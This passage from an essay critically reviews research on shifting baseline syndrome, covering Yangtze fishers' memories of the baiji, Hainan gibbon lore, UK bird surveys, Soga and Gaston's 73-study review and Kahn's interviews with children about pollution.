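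Fishers remembered the baiji better than the paddlefish, and Turvey thinks publicity explains the difference. Conservationists had campaigned for the dolphin through television programmes, posters and newspapers, while the paddlefish got almost no such attention. Among fishers who had never seen a baiji but knew of it, 60.8 per cent had learned of it from publicity and 47.6 per cent from people in their community, with some naming both. For the paddlefish, only 19.6 per cent had learned of it from publicity and 80.4 per cent from people in their community.

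These figures fit the idea that a baseline is less likely to fall completely when each generation can consult a source for itself. They are not a clean test of that idea, because fishers had other reasons to remember the baiji: there were legends about it, and a few baiji survived into this century. Publicity also did not replace talk among neighbours, from which nearly half of these fishers had learned about the dolphin.

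Fishers of all ages were strongly aware that the Yangtze had deteriorated and that its fish were running out. Younger fishers could therefore have complained about the river and asked for more fish, but not for the return of the paddlefish, because most of those who began in the 1990s did not know of it.

### Which knowledge goes first

The Hainan gibbon, an ape with about 35 members left, survives only in Bawangling, a nature reserve on the Chinese island of Hainan. It disappeared from six other reserves on the island within living memory, several decades earlier in some than in others. For *Differential loss of components of traditional ecological knowledge following a primate extinction*, Turvey, Bryant and McClune (2018) interviewed 709 people in villages around all seven reserves, so they could compare places that had lost the gibbon at different times.

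Only 99 people, or 14 per cent, offered any traditional knowledge about gibbons when asked for stories, uses or anything else they had heard. Their average age was 57.6, against 49.0 for the rest, and only three were under 30. Some told folktales. In one, hungry children go into the mountains to look for fruit and turn into gibbons. In some versions, a stepmother has driven them out. Others knew how gibbons behave, or how people had hunted and used them. Several mentioned chopsticks made from gibbon bone, which supposedly revealed poison in food.

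The folktales appear to have faded first. Among people who offered any gibbon lore, those in the three areas that had lost their gibbons decades before were significantly less likely to tell a folktale than those at Bawangling. There was no such drop in practical knowledge about hunting and using gibbons. Turvey and colleagues suggest that old people usually keep the stories, while younger people had learned practical things by going into the forest when gibbons still lived there.

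In two of the areas that had lost gibbons more recently, a few people told tales about "gibbons" that had tails, red backsides or a habit of raiding crops. They were describing monkeys, which are still common on the island. People had kept telling the gibbon stories, but about an animal they could still see.

The evidence of forgetting is weaker here, however, than on the Yangtze. The share of people who could offer some kind of gibbon lore did not differ between the areas, however long the gibbons had been gone. Accurate natural history was more common in most of the places without gibbons. Turvey and colleagues explain this by noting that most people offered only one item, so someone who knew no folktale would mention something else. That is reasonable, but it means that the survey measured which item came to mind first more than how much each person knew. And if old people have always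 been the storytellers, some of today's young villagers may become storytellers as they age.

Near Bawangling, 73.8 per cent of people recognized a photograph of a gibbon, compared with 30.6 to 70.3 per cent in the other areas. But in at least one area without gibbons, 80.2 per cent knew the standard Chinese word for gibbon, compared with 65.4 per cent at Bawangling.

Research elsewhere suggests that stories are not always forgotten first. Turvey and colleagues cite research among Māori elders in New Zealand, who remembered more about the cultural significance of the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile that had declined, than about its biology. In the Brazilian Amazon, knowledge of medicinal and edible plants was more easily lost than knowledge of firewood and of how to build canoes and houses. Whether knowledge survives may depend more on how much people still use it than on whether it takes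 the form of a story.

The Hainan interviewers also asked whether people knew of any animals that no longer lived in the area. Only 20 of the 709, or 2.8 per cent, named any. Nobody named the wolf or the dhole, a wild dog, although both survived on the island into the middle of the twentieth century. Only one person named an animal that had gone from the whole area, the tiger. Tigers vanished from Hainan thousands of years ago, and that person may well have been thinking of the Chinese zodiac.

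The answers don't quite establish Turvey's conclusion that Hainan's villagers seem to have no awareness of these older losses. Interviewers on the Yangtze had shown people a picture of the missing animal, but on Hainan they asked people to think of vanished animals unaided, in interviews of up to an hour. Some villagers might have recognized a wolf if anyone had shown them a picture of one. They probably thought of most of the animals they did mention because the interviewers had just asked about them.

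In *Shifting Baselines on a Tropical Forest Frontier*, Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2014) showed pictures of birds and mammals to 113 Akha villagers in south-west China, aged 20 to 60, and asked them to name the animals in their own language. Hunting had wiped out many local species within the previous 20 to 50 years, and no villager could give the specific name of a bird that had vanished. Villagers over 40 did no better than younger ones, so the results do not fit a simple pattern of older people remembering what younger people don't. The researchers based their list of vanished birds partly on which species they would expect in such a place, so it may include some that never lived there.

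The result for mammals was the opposite, with villagers naming the vanished species better than the living ones. The test included only four vanished mammals, mostly striking animals, and several people said they knew them only from television documentaries. As with the baiji, an outside source had kept the names in circulation. But people can learn an animal's name from a documentary without learning that it once lived in a nearby forest.

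Turvey suggests that forgetting might be unusually fast in China because upheavals over the past century, including collectivization and demands for political conformity, disrupted village life across the country. On Hainan, the state pressed indigenous communities to adopt the ways of the Han majority, and they lost their own traditions faster in the second half of the twentieth century. A community that has kept its language and customs might remember longer. Some remarkable cases suggest this, so the findings from the Yangtze and Hainan may not apply to all human societies.

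### Memories that may have lasted for thousands of years

The longest-lasting memories claimed are from Australia. In *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, Nunn and Reid (2015) argue that Aboriginal stories about the sea flooding the land, from 21 places around the mainland coast, preserve memories of the rise in sea level after the last ice age. For selected stories, they worked out how much lower the sea must have been for the details to be true, then used the known history of sea level to calculate when anyone could last have seen the coast that way. The resulting ages range from about 7,250 to 13,070 years.

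If they are right, the "floating gap" between recent memory and the age of origins is not inevitable. Stone Pages' *Indigenous Australian storytelling records sea level rises 7,000 years ago* (2016) reports an earlier view that oral accounts could not last more than 800 years.

The method can date the event a story would describe if it were a memory, but it cannot show that the story is a memory. The sea around Australia reached roughly its present level some seven thousand years ago, so any story of drowned land read as a memory of that rise will be dated to at least that long ago. People living on a shallow coast with islands offshore might also have guessed that the islands were once joined to the mainland, or made up a story about it. The presence of similar stories around the whole coast counts in favour of memory, but we would need to know how many Aboriginal stories describe coastal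 changes that never happened to judge how strongly.

In the simple model given earlier, each generation keeps a fixed fraction of what the last one believed. At 25 years to a generation, a story would be retold 290 times in 7,250 years, and half of it would survive only if every generation kept about 99.8 per cent. Ordinary conversation is far less accurate than that, so something must have corrected the errors along the way.

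Reid points to what Stone Pages describes as "cross-generational cross-checking", in which members of different generations make sure that a story is told correctly. According to Kennedy's *Research details ancient memories*, Nunn believes that Australia's harsh environment forced each generation to pass on its knowledge systematically to survive. Nunn also calls the time span "quite exceptional" and thinks that no other culture appears to match it. The stories are therefore evidence of what a society can remember when it organizes itself to do so, but a poor guide to what will happen to memories that nobody looks after.

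Māori traditions about the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, cover a shorter and more believable span. The moa probably died out more than 500 years ago, and people were still passing on these traditions when collectors wrote them down in the nineteenth century. Turvey and colleagues note that the traditions consist largely of hunting methods. If so, people passed on practical knowledge for several centuries after everyone who had used it had died, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid forgetting on the Yangtze.

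But the traditions were written down long after the last hunt, and nobody can compare them with an earlier version. People may also have worked out part of the story from remains. The Yukaghir of Siberia, who found mammoths frozen in the ground, told of an animal that had died out after eating all the trees and turning the land into tundra. The account is correct about the extinction, but it could easily have started with the carcasses, without any memory passed down from people who had seen a live mammoth. Moa bones could have prompted stories in the same way.

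Names are also unreliable. In the later seventeenth century, people on Mauritius reported seeing dodos when the true dodo was probably already extinct. They were using its name for another flightless bird, the red hen. A traditional account can therefore preserve an animal's name after the animal itself has been forgotten. Turvey considers bolder identifications highly speculative, such as the proposal that Algonquian legends of giant beavers recall a species that became extinct around ten thousand years ago. Those legends could also be simply invented stories.

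### What interviewers can and cannot learn

Interviews are a good way to recover what eyewitnesses know. The Yangtze fishers supplied more than 300 records of when they had last seen a baiji, a paddlefish or a Reeves' shad, a third species that has probably gone from the river. *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems* (Turvey, Risley and colleagues, 2012) used these records to study how the decline of the dolphin related to that of the fish. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, several people described a large tree-dwelling animal that matched no living native mammal, and one man demanded to know why the researchers had brought no picture of it. The animal may have been a rodent that scientists know only from recent fossils.

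Fast forgetting would make some of this testimony more valuable. Turvey reasons that if communities soon forget a species that has gone, people who still talk about a supposedly extinct animal may be right that it is still there. This argument holds only where forgetting is fast, and the moa traditions suggest that it isn't always.

It is harder to show by interview that someone does not know something. Prompts help people remember, but they can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. On Hainan the researchers guarded against this by including a photograph of a giant anteater, which lives in Central and South America, to see who would claim it as local. No similar check can reveal when someone knows about a loss but doesn't think of it, or doesn't care to mention it to a stranger.

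*Fishers’ Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* describes perceptions as interpretations that people form in the light of their own lives, which can vary among people who know the same facts. An interviewer who asks only whether the present catch is poor may therefore mistake a difference in standards for a difference in knowledge.

One round of interviews cannot show whether people's ignorance will last. The man on the Yangtze who had never heard of the paddlefish was sitting within earshot of someone who had caught one, and only a second visit could show whether he later asked about it.

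## Surveys checked against records, and the review of 73 studies

Few places have independent records that researchers can compare with people's memories. In Britain, volunteers have counted breeding birds by standard methods since the 1960s, so some of the most careful tests of shifting baseline syndrome are about ordinary garden birds.

### Garden birds in Yorkshire and south-east England

Papworth and colleagues used their two-part test on 50 people in a Yorkshire village. They asked each person to name the three most common birds at the time and the three most common 20 years earlier, then compared the answers with bird counts. Older people were more accurate than younger people about the past, but not about the present. Greater knowledge of birds should have made older people more accurate about both periods, so the result points to generational amnesia.

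Eighteen of the villagers, or 36 per cent, named the same three birds for both dates, which could be personal amnesia or an accurate memory of birds that had not changed. Jones (2021) points out in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* that the survey covered a small area and the bird records covered a short period, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Jones's own survey, published with three colleagues in 2020 as *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, was much larger. In the summer of 2018, 330 people in south-east England completed an online questionnaire about ten bird species. They ranked the ones they recognized from most common to rarest, both for the present and for the year they were 18. They also said whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same in between.

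The researchers compared these answers with bird counts for each person's county, which went back to 1966. Of the species covered, tree pipits had declined across England by 86 per cent in about 50 years and house sparrows by 70 per cent in about 40, while collared doves had roughly quadrupled.

To score each ranking, Jones used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of birds the person ranked, and *d* is the gap between a bird's place in the person's ranking and its place in the counts. A perfect match scores 1 and a reversed order scores −1. Someone who ranked ten birds correctly except for swapping the most common with the rarest would have two gaps of nine places and score about 0.02.

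Age made no significant difference to people's scores for the present. For the year when they were 18, scores rose by 0.007 with each year of age, so a 65-year-old would be expected to score about 0.28 higher than a 25-year-old. Jones and colleagues conclude that the younger people showed generational amnesia.

That conclusion goes further than the questions allow. A 65-year-old had to remember 1971 and a 25-year-old 2011, so the younger person did worse despite being asked about a more recent year, which both had lived through. Younger people may have paid less attention to birds at 18, or remembered them less well. But the researchers did not ask them about the 1970s, so the scores cannot show whether anyone had told them what it was like then. The Yorkshire survey came closer to testing transmission, because everyone was asked about the same date and anyone too young to remember it had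 to rely on others.

Rankings also miss part of the loss. If every species halved, the order would stay the same, so a person could get a perfect score for both dates without knowing that bird numbers had fallen. *Drivers of the changing abundance of European birds at two spatial scales* estimates that the United Kingdom had 38 million fewer breeding birds in 2018 than in 1966, a fall of 19 per cent, with the steep decline ending around 1992.

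Age made no significant difference to how often people were right about whether each species had increased or declined since they were 18. Those who recognized more species did better, partly because they had more chances to answer correctly.

The survey found little personal amnesia. Of 199 people who had lived in the region both at 18 and in 2018, and whose local birds had changed in that time, 37 ranked the birds in the same order for both dates. Only four of them, or 2 per cent of the 199, gave an order that exactly matched the current counts, as someone who projected the present onto the past would do. Even counting all 37 gives 19 per cent, about half the Yorkshire figure.

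Jones and colleagues then tested whether people with a lower baseline were less concerned. People rated how much conservation attention each species needed, from 0 to 5. For house sparrows, the odds of giving a higher score rose by 3.6 per cent with each year of age, so they were about four times as high for a 65-year-old as for a 25-year-old. The pattern was similar for tree pipits but not for cuckoos, which had also declined steeply.

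Jones and colleagues see this as evidence that generational amnesia reduces support for conservation. But older people also gave higher scores to blue tits and goldfinches, which are both more common in England than they were 50 years ago, so older people may just score birds more generously. The tree pipit provides better evidence. People who thought its numbers had stayed the same had 85 per cent lower odds of giving it a higher score than people who thought it was declining. This links concern to beliefs about its decline, but only for one species, and the result was barely statistically significant.

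The respondents may also know more than most people. The researchers advertised the questionnaire to academics, conservation charities and bird groups, and assumed that everyone who took part already had some interest in nature.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes ordinary

A person's sense of normal weather can change within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied more than two billion US social media posts. They compared how much people in each county posted about the weather each week with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year.

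People remarked on unusual temperatures, but less so when the same temperatures had recurred in recent years. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced roughly two to eight years earlier. With a baseline that recent, people can fail to remark on even a large change if it is steady. Suppose a county warms by 0.03 degrees a year and its people compare each summer with the one five years before. They will always notice a difference of 0.15 degrees, although after a century the county will be three degrees warmer. Using climate projections, the researchers found that temperatures measured against such a moving baseline would seem close to normal throughout this century.

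They also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures made posts more negative, and this effect did not fade as remarks about the weather did. People seem to have kept disliking the weather after they stopped mentioning it, so a lack of complaints does not show that they were content.

The study measured what people chose to talk about and did not test their memory of past summers. Someone may find a hot August too ordinary to mention but still know that Augusts used to be cooler. People who post on social media may also differ from the rest of the population.

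People may still notice extremes that break records. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey of 1,605 people who compared the weather of 2022 with that of earlier years. Those who had experienced more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say that daytime heat had worsened. The effect was small, less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale for each such day, and record heat had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

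### Reserve managers, medicinal plants and a recovering river

Pauly's original complaint was about professionals, and the best direct test of it contradicted him. Jones asked nature reserve managers in the United Kingdom about six bird species on their own sites. For each species, they estimated how many pairs there were, the most the reserve could hold and the number they thought it should aim for. Jones then paired more experienced managers with less experienced ones and compared their answers.

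Experience had no significant effect on any of these estimates for any of the species. A small study can miss a real difference, so Jones also estimated how large the differences might be. They were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger survey confirmed them. Jones concludes that the syndrome may be less of a threat to conservation management than people had thought.

This is good evidence against the idea that managers' personal baselines fall with each new generation. But if managers of every age rely on the same recent records, they will agree with each other and can still all start from too late a date. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* reports that planners based the 2012 restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank on data from only the previous ten years, which left out two centuries of losses. A survey comparing older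 and younger staff could not detect this kind of mistake, because both groups would make it.

Short records can also hide differences between generations. Jones repeated the garden-bird survey in Finland, where annual counts went back only to 1984, so Jones could not check what older people said about earlier decades. When a study covers only part of the range of ages or dates, researchers need more participants to detect the same effect, up to 45 per cent more by Jones's estimate.

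In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) report another contrary result, from two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil that use medicinal trees and shrubs. One community lies beside a forest damaged by fire and logging, the other beside a forest fragment that a sugar company guards. The researchers expected bigger differences between young and old where the forest was in worse condition.

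Da Silva and colleagues showed people pictures of the ten native plants that residents had mentioned most often, and asked whether each had become more or less available since their childhood or since they first knew it. Answers did not differ significantly between age groups in either community. The researchers suggest that people may have passed on what they knew, and that many of these plants also grow in small orchards, where young people still see them.

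But the result is compatible with a shifting baseline, because each generation can report the same loss from its own starting point, like the scientists in the example of the shrinking fish stock. The Brazilian researchers recorded only whether a plant had increased, declined or stayed the same, so a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who had each seen a decline would give the same answer. They also had no records of how common the plants used to be, so they could not check who was right.

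Knowledge of the plants themselves did differ with age. Residents listed all the medicinal plants they knew from the forest, and some of the older groups named significantly more than some of the younger ones. People aged 58 to 67 living beside the guarded forest, for example, named more than those under 38. The plant lists support da Silva and colleagues' description of knowledge as relatively consistent across ages less well than their results on availability do. The state of the forest made no clear difference to the age gap, so damage to a forest does not necessarily make people forget it faster.

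The Harbin survey, which compared people's answers with official figures, shows that a community can keep a fairly accurate picture of change. Most of the 1,018 respondents correctly described what had happened to green space, water quality and the number of fish species. More than four-fifths answered even the question about fish, which few people can see. The place had declined before it recovered, so respondents could not have answered correctly just by assuming that things always get worse.

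According to *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, people who learned about local nature from state-run television knew less about its earlier condition. One woman repeated a programme's false claim that the river had never been seriously polluted in this century. People with more education knew more about both the past and the present. Residents who had often visited the old town before its redevelopment knew less about the new one, perhaps because they no longer had reasons to go there. One 88-year-old retired engineer, who had worked at a pumping plant in the old town, saw no point in going back.

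### What the review of 73 studies counted

Soga and Gaston's 2024 review is the broadest evidence on whether these results form a pattern. They searched for studies that related people's age or years of experience to how they perceived environmental change. Studies had to be quantitative, include more than ten people and cover an age range of more than five years. They left out studies that asked only whether people supported environmental action, because someone can support it whatever their baseline.

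They found 73 studies from 30 countries. Four of these measured two kinds of perception, such as fish abundance and pollution, so the review contains 77 measures. More than half concern the climate, and 60 of the 77 come from people such as farmers and fishers who make their living from natural resources. Some of the counts in the review's text are misprinted, but its tables give consistent numbers:

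| What the study was about | Measures | Older people had higher baselines | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people had higher baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

The studies' questions and methods differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average the results, so they used vote counting, which gives each measure one vote for the direction of its result. A survey of 20 people counts as much as a survey of 2,000, and a tiny difference counts as much as a large one, even if the tiny one is not statistically significant. If a measure covered several results, such as answers about different species, it counted as unclear unless more than 70 per cent of them pointed the same way.

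They then applied a sign test, which works like checking whether a coin is fair. If age made no difference, older people would have the higher baseline about half the time. Soga and Gaston set aside the 13 unclear measures and found that older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the remaining 64, or 86 per cent. The chance of getting at least 55 heads in 64 tosses of a fair coin is:

*P* = [C(64, 55) + C(64, 56) + … + C(64, 64)] / 2⁶⁴

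C(64, 55) is the number of ways 55 of the 64 tosses can come up heads. The resulting probability is about two in a billion.

Leaving out the unclear measures makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Counting them lowers the share from 86 to 71 per cent overall, and from 77 to 57 per cent among the climate studies. But even if all 13 unclear measures had gone the other way, the split would be 55 to 22, which would happen by chance well under once in a thousand times. The direction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided the published studies are a fair sample.

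Fisheries researchers often set out to look for age differences, and Soga and Gaston suspect that studies that found none may have gone unpublished. This could help explain why 22 of the 23 measures of resource depletion show the same pattern. But fish stocks have also fallen steeply, and older fishers have more to report because they have seen more of the decline. It would take 46 unpublished measures with the opposite result to balance the overall tally, which seems a lot for such a small field. Publication bias is more likely to have exaggerated the pattern than to have created it.

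Soga and Gaston scored the quality of each study out of 5, based on how well the researchers chose their sample and allowed for other differences between people. The average was 2.0. Most samples were at least somewhat representative, but only about one in six studies gave a reason for its sample size. None compared the people who answered with those who refused. About half accounted for at least one other factor, such as gender, that might explain a difference between young and old. Without such checks, an apparent effect of age could come from schooling, income or occupation.

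Counting how many studies found a difference in each direction also doesn't show how large the differences were. In one reviewed study from Alaska, the share of people who thought their water had become worse or scarcer was more than 70 per cent lower among younger people than older people. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80 per cent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference between generations. Soga and Gaston did not have enough data to estimate the typical size of the difference.

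A more basic problem is that only some researchers asked people directly what they regarded as normal or healthy. Others asked how much the environment had changed, which Soga and Gaston acknowledge is a less direct measure of baselines. Suppose the climate has warmed steadily since 1970, and a survey asks people how much it has changed in their lifetime. A 70-year-old may say "a lot" and a 25-year-old "a little", and both may be right. The review would count this as a higher baseline among older people, although, as with the fishers' best catches, it may reflect only a difference in experience.

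Every study in the review also surveyed people at only one point in time. None tracked whether a population's baselines fell, so the review cannot separate the effects of age from those of cohort.

### Could older people be misremembering?

A gap between young and old might also arise because older people misremember the past. Soga and Gaston think this probably had little effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really had deteriorated. Older people are therefore unlikely to have invented the decline, but they could have exaggerated it, and most of the studies did not give the detailed historical records needed to check.

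Many people can believe that something has declined even when there is little evidence that it has. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) found from surveys in at least 60 countries that people believe others have become less kind, honest and decent. People have been saying so for at least 70 years. Yet when surveys asked people how those around them were behaving at the time, the answers hardly changed from decade to decade.

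Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion by two well-known habits of mind. People hear and notice more about bad behaviour than good, so the present looks bad. The emotion attached to bad memories also tends to fade faster than that attached to good ones, so the past looks better than it was. In line with this account, people did not see the same decline in those they knew well or in the years before they were born.

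The literature on baselines raises an objection to Mastroianni and Gilbert's main evidence. If people behaved worse each decade but also came to expect less of each other, their ratings might stay the same despite a real decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert also point to evidence that does not depend on people's standards, such as laboratory games in which strangers have become more likely to cooperate since the 1950s. This makes it more likely that the perceived decline is an illusion, though choices in a laboratory game are only a small part of moral behaviour.

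Memory illusions seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If older people remembered nature as better than it was, they would report a decline wherever they lived, but people in Harbin tended to say that things had improved, and most were right. This bias should also make older people less accurate about the past than the young, but in both English bird surveys they were more accurate. However, most of the studies in the review did not check people's memories against records.

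Apparent mistakes in people's answers can also come from the records. *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts* compared weather data with what people in a monsoon region said about winter cold. In the midlands, most people correctly said winters had become less cold. In the lowlands, where the records showed no clear trend, the answers split almost evenly between colder, less cold and no change.

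People in the highlands said winters had become colder, although temperatures there had risen over 37 years. Their memories may be more accurate than this comparison suggests, because some of the highland data were missing and the number of extremely cold days and nights had been increasing. People may have been remembering the worst nights, which matter more than the average temperature to anyone with animals or crops.

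### When wildlife comes back

The number of sparrowhawks in England roughly doubled between 1975 and 2016, so a 20-year-old may find it ordinary to see one in the garden when a grandparent would have been surprised. If people judge by what they first knew, lifting baselines should be common wherever nature recovers.

Roman, Dunphy-Daly and colleagues (2015), in *Lifting baselines to address the consequences of conservation success*, report that some ocean predators have begun to recover after generations of decline, but many people's baselines haven't adjusted and they see the animals as invaders. Someone who grew up on a coast without these predators may think their absence is natural and treat their return as a problem. Roman and colleagues want people to raise their baselines deliberately, so that they recognize a recovery and make room for it.

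Jones warns that a lifting baseline can also make people forget. Once they take the recovered state for granted, they may forget how bad things had been and what it took to improve them. A good could then be at risk again because the people who enjoy it do not know it ever needed protecting.

There is little evidence on how often baselines rise. Younger people had the higher baseline in only 9 of the 77 measures that Soga and Gaston reviewed, and most of those results were not statistically significant. Among the reserve managers, Jones found signs of a lifting baseline for one of the six bird species. But almost all the reviewed studies took place where the environment was getting worse, so they could hardly have found many lifting baselines even if these are common elsewhere.

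## Children and the loss of contact with nature

Most people surveyed about fish, birds and forests were adults, so their answers show little about when in life they formed their baseline. If Kahn is right that people form it in childhood, children who spend less time outdoors will start with a poorer idea of what nature can be.

### What the Houston children knew

For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, Kahn and Friedman interviewed 72 first, third and fifth graders, aged about 7, 9 and 11, in a poor part of Houston. They asked whether the children knew about environmental problems, talked about them at home, valued nature and did anything to help it. They also described an imaginary case of people polluting a waterway and asked whether this would be wrong and why.

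Most of the children thought it would violate a moral obligation. They mainly cited harm to people, and much less often said that nature itself deserves moral consideration.

Of the children, 48 knew about pollution, but only 24 thought that Houston had any. At least 24 children, a third of the group, therefore knew about pollution but did not think their own city had it. According to Kahn, the children who knew about pollution could often explain it well. In the University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist*, Kahn, who lived in Houston at the time, remembers often waking up "overpowered by the smell of oil refineries", a smell that the children woke up to as well.

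Kahn attributed this to the children's lack of experience of cleaner places. If children everywhere learn what is normal in this way, and each generation grows up in a more damaged world than the last, generational amnesia follows.

The interviews offer some indirect support for the claim about the Houston children, but none for the claim about successive generations. The explanation predicts that children who had spent time in cleaner places would be more likely to call Houston polluted, but Kahn and Friedman did not test this.

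There are also simpler explanations. Kahn, Severson and Ruckert concede in *The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature* (2009) that the children may not have learned about their local pollution yet. A teacher can explain what smog is without mentioning that Houston has it. A seven-year-old may also know little of Houston beyond a few streets, or may think pollution always looks like black smoke. Children would probably outgrow mistakes like these, whereas Kahn's theory requires the mistake to last into adulthood. Kahn and Friedman reported that developmental factors limited the children's awareness of environmental problems, which suggests that some of the children were still learning.

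Kahn and Friedman did not measure Houston's pollution. They relied on the city's standing as one of the most polluted in the United States, which is reasonable evidence of pollution in the city as a whole but not of how pollution levels had changed. Papworth's two-part test for shifting baseline syndrome requires evidence of a real change. If Houston's air had become cleaner since the parents were young, the children would have had no loss to forget. The sample also included no older people who might have remembered a cleaner city.

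Kahn and colleagues cite a 1982 study of smog in Los Angeles that comes closer to a test, because some residents had recently arrived from elsewhere. Long-term residents judged the smog less harmful to their health than newcomers did. This fits the idea that people notice pollution by comparing it with what they are used to. But people who suffered badly from smog may have moved away, leaving behind those who minded it less. And if residents got used to the smog, they did so within their own lives, so the study provides little evidence about what children inherit.

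### Interviews in Brazil, Lisbon and Colombia

Kahn later took part in similar interviews with children in a Brazilian city, in a remote part of the Amazon rainforest and in Lisbon. The 120 people in the Lisbon study were aged about 10 to 19. Interviewers asked them 42 questions, including whether it would be all right if everyone in the city threw their rubbish in the river.

In all these places, children knew that dirty water could harm birds and insects and spoil the look of a place, and they thought it wrong to pollute a river. Only about 4 per cent gave reasons based on the moral standing of nature itself. Even so, the findings count against the idea that a harsh urban childhood leaves people with no feeling for nature.

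Kahn and colleagues report on how children in Brazil and Lisbon valued nature and reasoned about harming it. In their account, only the Houston children knew about pollution in general but missed it at home. The University of Washington reports that Kahn found "similar beliefs about nature" in Brazil and Portugal, but this does not mean that the children there also overlooked the pollution around them.

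One of the Portuguese students remembered seeing a dolphin in the Tagus, the river that flows past Lisbon. Kahn mentions this memory when discussing how much it matters for young people to experience natural wonders. Such a sighting could also give one student a much richer idea of the river than classmates have, so people of the same age need not share a baseline.

Pizza and Posada (2020), in *You Have the river to throw it away*, found that Colombian children of all ages tended to expect people to damage the environment, even when nobody had anything to gain by it. They suggest this could come from growing up in degraded places. If so, such places may affect what children expect of other people as well as of a river. But children could also form this expectation from lessons and news reports about environmental damage, without having seen much of it themselves.

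### Kahn's recent restatements

Kahn has not always mentioned the rival explanation of the Houston result. Speaking to Venkatesh in *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, Kahn simply called the children's answers an example of environmental generational amnesia. In 2026 Kahn described the research as "still modest", but said that the supporting findings were consistent across environments and cultures.

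Many surveys in the 2024 review found higher baselines among older people, but this consistency is less reassuring because the surveys share a weakness. They cannot show whether those people formed their baselines at six, at sixteen or in their first job. The age at which baselines form separates Kahn's theory from Pauly's, and Kahn (2026), in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, still holds that they form in childhood.

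Kahn now explains the amnesia by drawing on Jean Piaget, the developmental psychologist who argued that children build their understanding of the world from what they find around them. A child who has known only a damaged landscape can form a coherent picture of nature that fits everything the child has seen but is wrong about what a healthy landscape looks like. Kahn calls this a "tragic success" of normal learning. This explains well how a low baseline could form without anyone being careless or stupid. But it does not explain why the baseline is so hard to change, because Piaget also thought that children revise their ideas when new experiences do not fit them.

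One of Kahn's anecdotes suggests that childhood may not be decisive. In *Environmental, generational amnesia*, Kahn describes building a cabin as a teenager next to a forest of very old trees. Loggers have since cut the forest five times, and the last time they left only trees about 11 inches thick. Kahn walked the land and cried, but visitors from the city think the forest is reasonably healthy. Kahn attributes this to their experience of cities and of land in worse condition. But Kahn and the visitors could belong to the same generation and differ only in where they have spent their time. Kahn also came to know the old forest well after early childhood, and still measures later forests against it.

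Kahn has also said that people do at some point realize that their childhood baseline is wrong, "but you don't understand it at a visceral level". He thus accepts that people can correct their beliefs about the past. His remaining claim, that the correction doesn't change how they feel, is harder to test. Kahn and colleagues imagine telling someone what humans have lost in their relation with nature and getting the reply, "I don't think we're missing anything." Someone with generational amnesia might say this, but so might someone who knows the history and is content with the present, or who has good reason to disagree about what matters. If researchers count every such reply as a symptom, no answer could count against the theory.

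A fairer test would give the same historical evidence to people who grew up in damaged places and people who grew up in healthier ones, then measure how much each group changed its view of what is acceptable. If Kahn is right, people from damaged places would accept the facts but change their standards less.

Kahn's favoured remedy is experience of nature. In the University of Washington's *What counts as nature* (2017), Kahn said that just trying to teach people the importance of nature would not work, because "they have to interact with it". This seems too strong for knowledge, since many Yangtze fishers learned about the baiji through publicity alone, but it may be right about attachment to nature.

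In *The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, Kahn and Weiss recommend that children have broader and deeper contact with nature, including, where possible, "big nature", their term for wilder nature. They illustrate this with observations of children at a forest preschool. In related work listed by the University of Washington, researchers recorded children at a Seattle preschool hanging from branches, imitating animals and waiting quietly to see what would happen. These observations show what children do in such places, but finding out whether they grow up with higher baselines would require following them for years and comparing them with similar children who went to ordinary preschools.

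### The extinction of experience as a cycle

Robert Pyle, who grew up near the suburbs of Denver, wrote in the 1993 memoir *The Thunder Tree* that books and films could not replace direct contact with nature. Pyle wrote that losing this contact implies "a cycle of disaffection that can have disastrous consequences".

In this cycle, people who encounter fewer plants and animals know and care less about them, so builders and officials meet less resistance when they remove natural places. The next generation has fewer of these places to visit and grows up with even less contact with nature.

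*Extinction of experience* (Soga and Gaston, 2016) reviews research on each part of this cycle and distinguishes two causes of lost contact with nature. People may lose the opportunity, because there is nowhere natural nearby, or they may lose the wish to go, which the paper calls orientation. A new park helps only with the lack of opportunity. The table gives some of the evidence the paper cites for each link, with a reason for caution about each.

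| Link in the cycle | What researchers found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer places nearby, so fewer encounters | Finns who lived farther from green space had less contact with nature | Nature lovers may choose to live near green space |
| Less attachment, so fewer encounters | In Brisbane, emotional connection with nature affected park use more than the amount of green space nearby | Visiting parks may itself create the connection |
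| Fewer encounters, so less attachment | British people who grew up in the countryside felt closer to nature than those who grew up in towns | Their families may have differed in other ways |
| Fewer encounters, so less concern and action | Among more than 1,000 Americans, those who hiked or played in the woods as children had greener attitudes and habits | Adults who care about nature may remember such childhoods better |
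| Less concern, so fewer places | In Hong Kong, people who visited green spaces more often were willing to pay more to restore lost ones | Saying one would pay does not create a park |

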